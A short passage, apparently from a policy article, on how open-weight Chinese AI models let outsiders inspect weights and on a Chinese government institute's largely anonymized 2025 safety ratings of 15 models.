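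Open weights also give outsiders an advantage they lack with most leading American models. Anyone with enough computing power can run a Chinese open-weight model privately, scan its weights and publish the results without the developer's permission. But outsiders usually don't have the training data or a trusted earlier version of the model. Chinese evaluators may have closer contact with the developers, but they don't always share what they learn. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a Chinese government research institute, which in July 2025 rated two of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as high-risk and nine as medium-risk. The institute anonymized most of its results, so buyers often can't tell which model a warning refers to.
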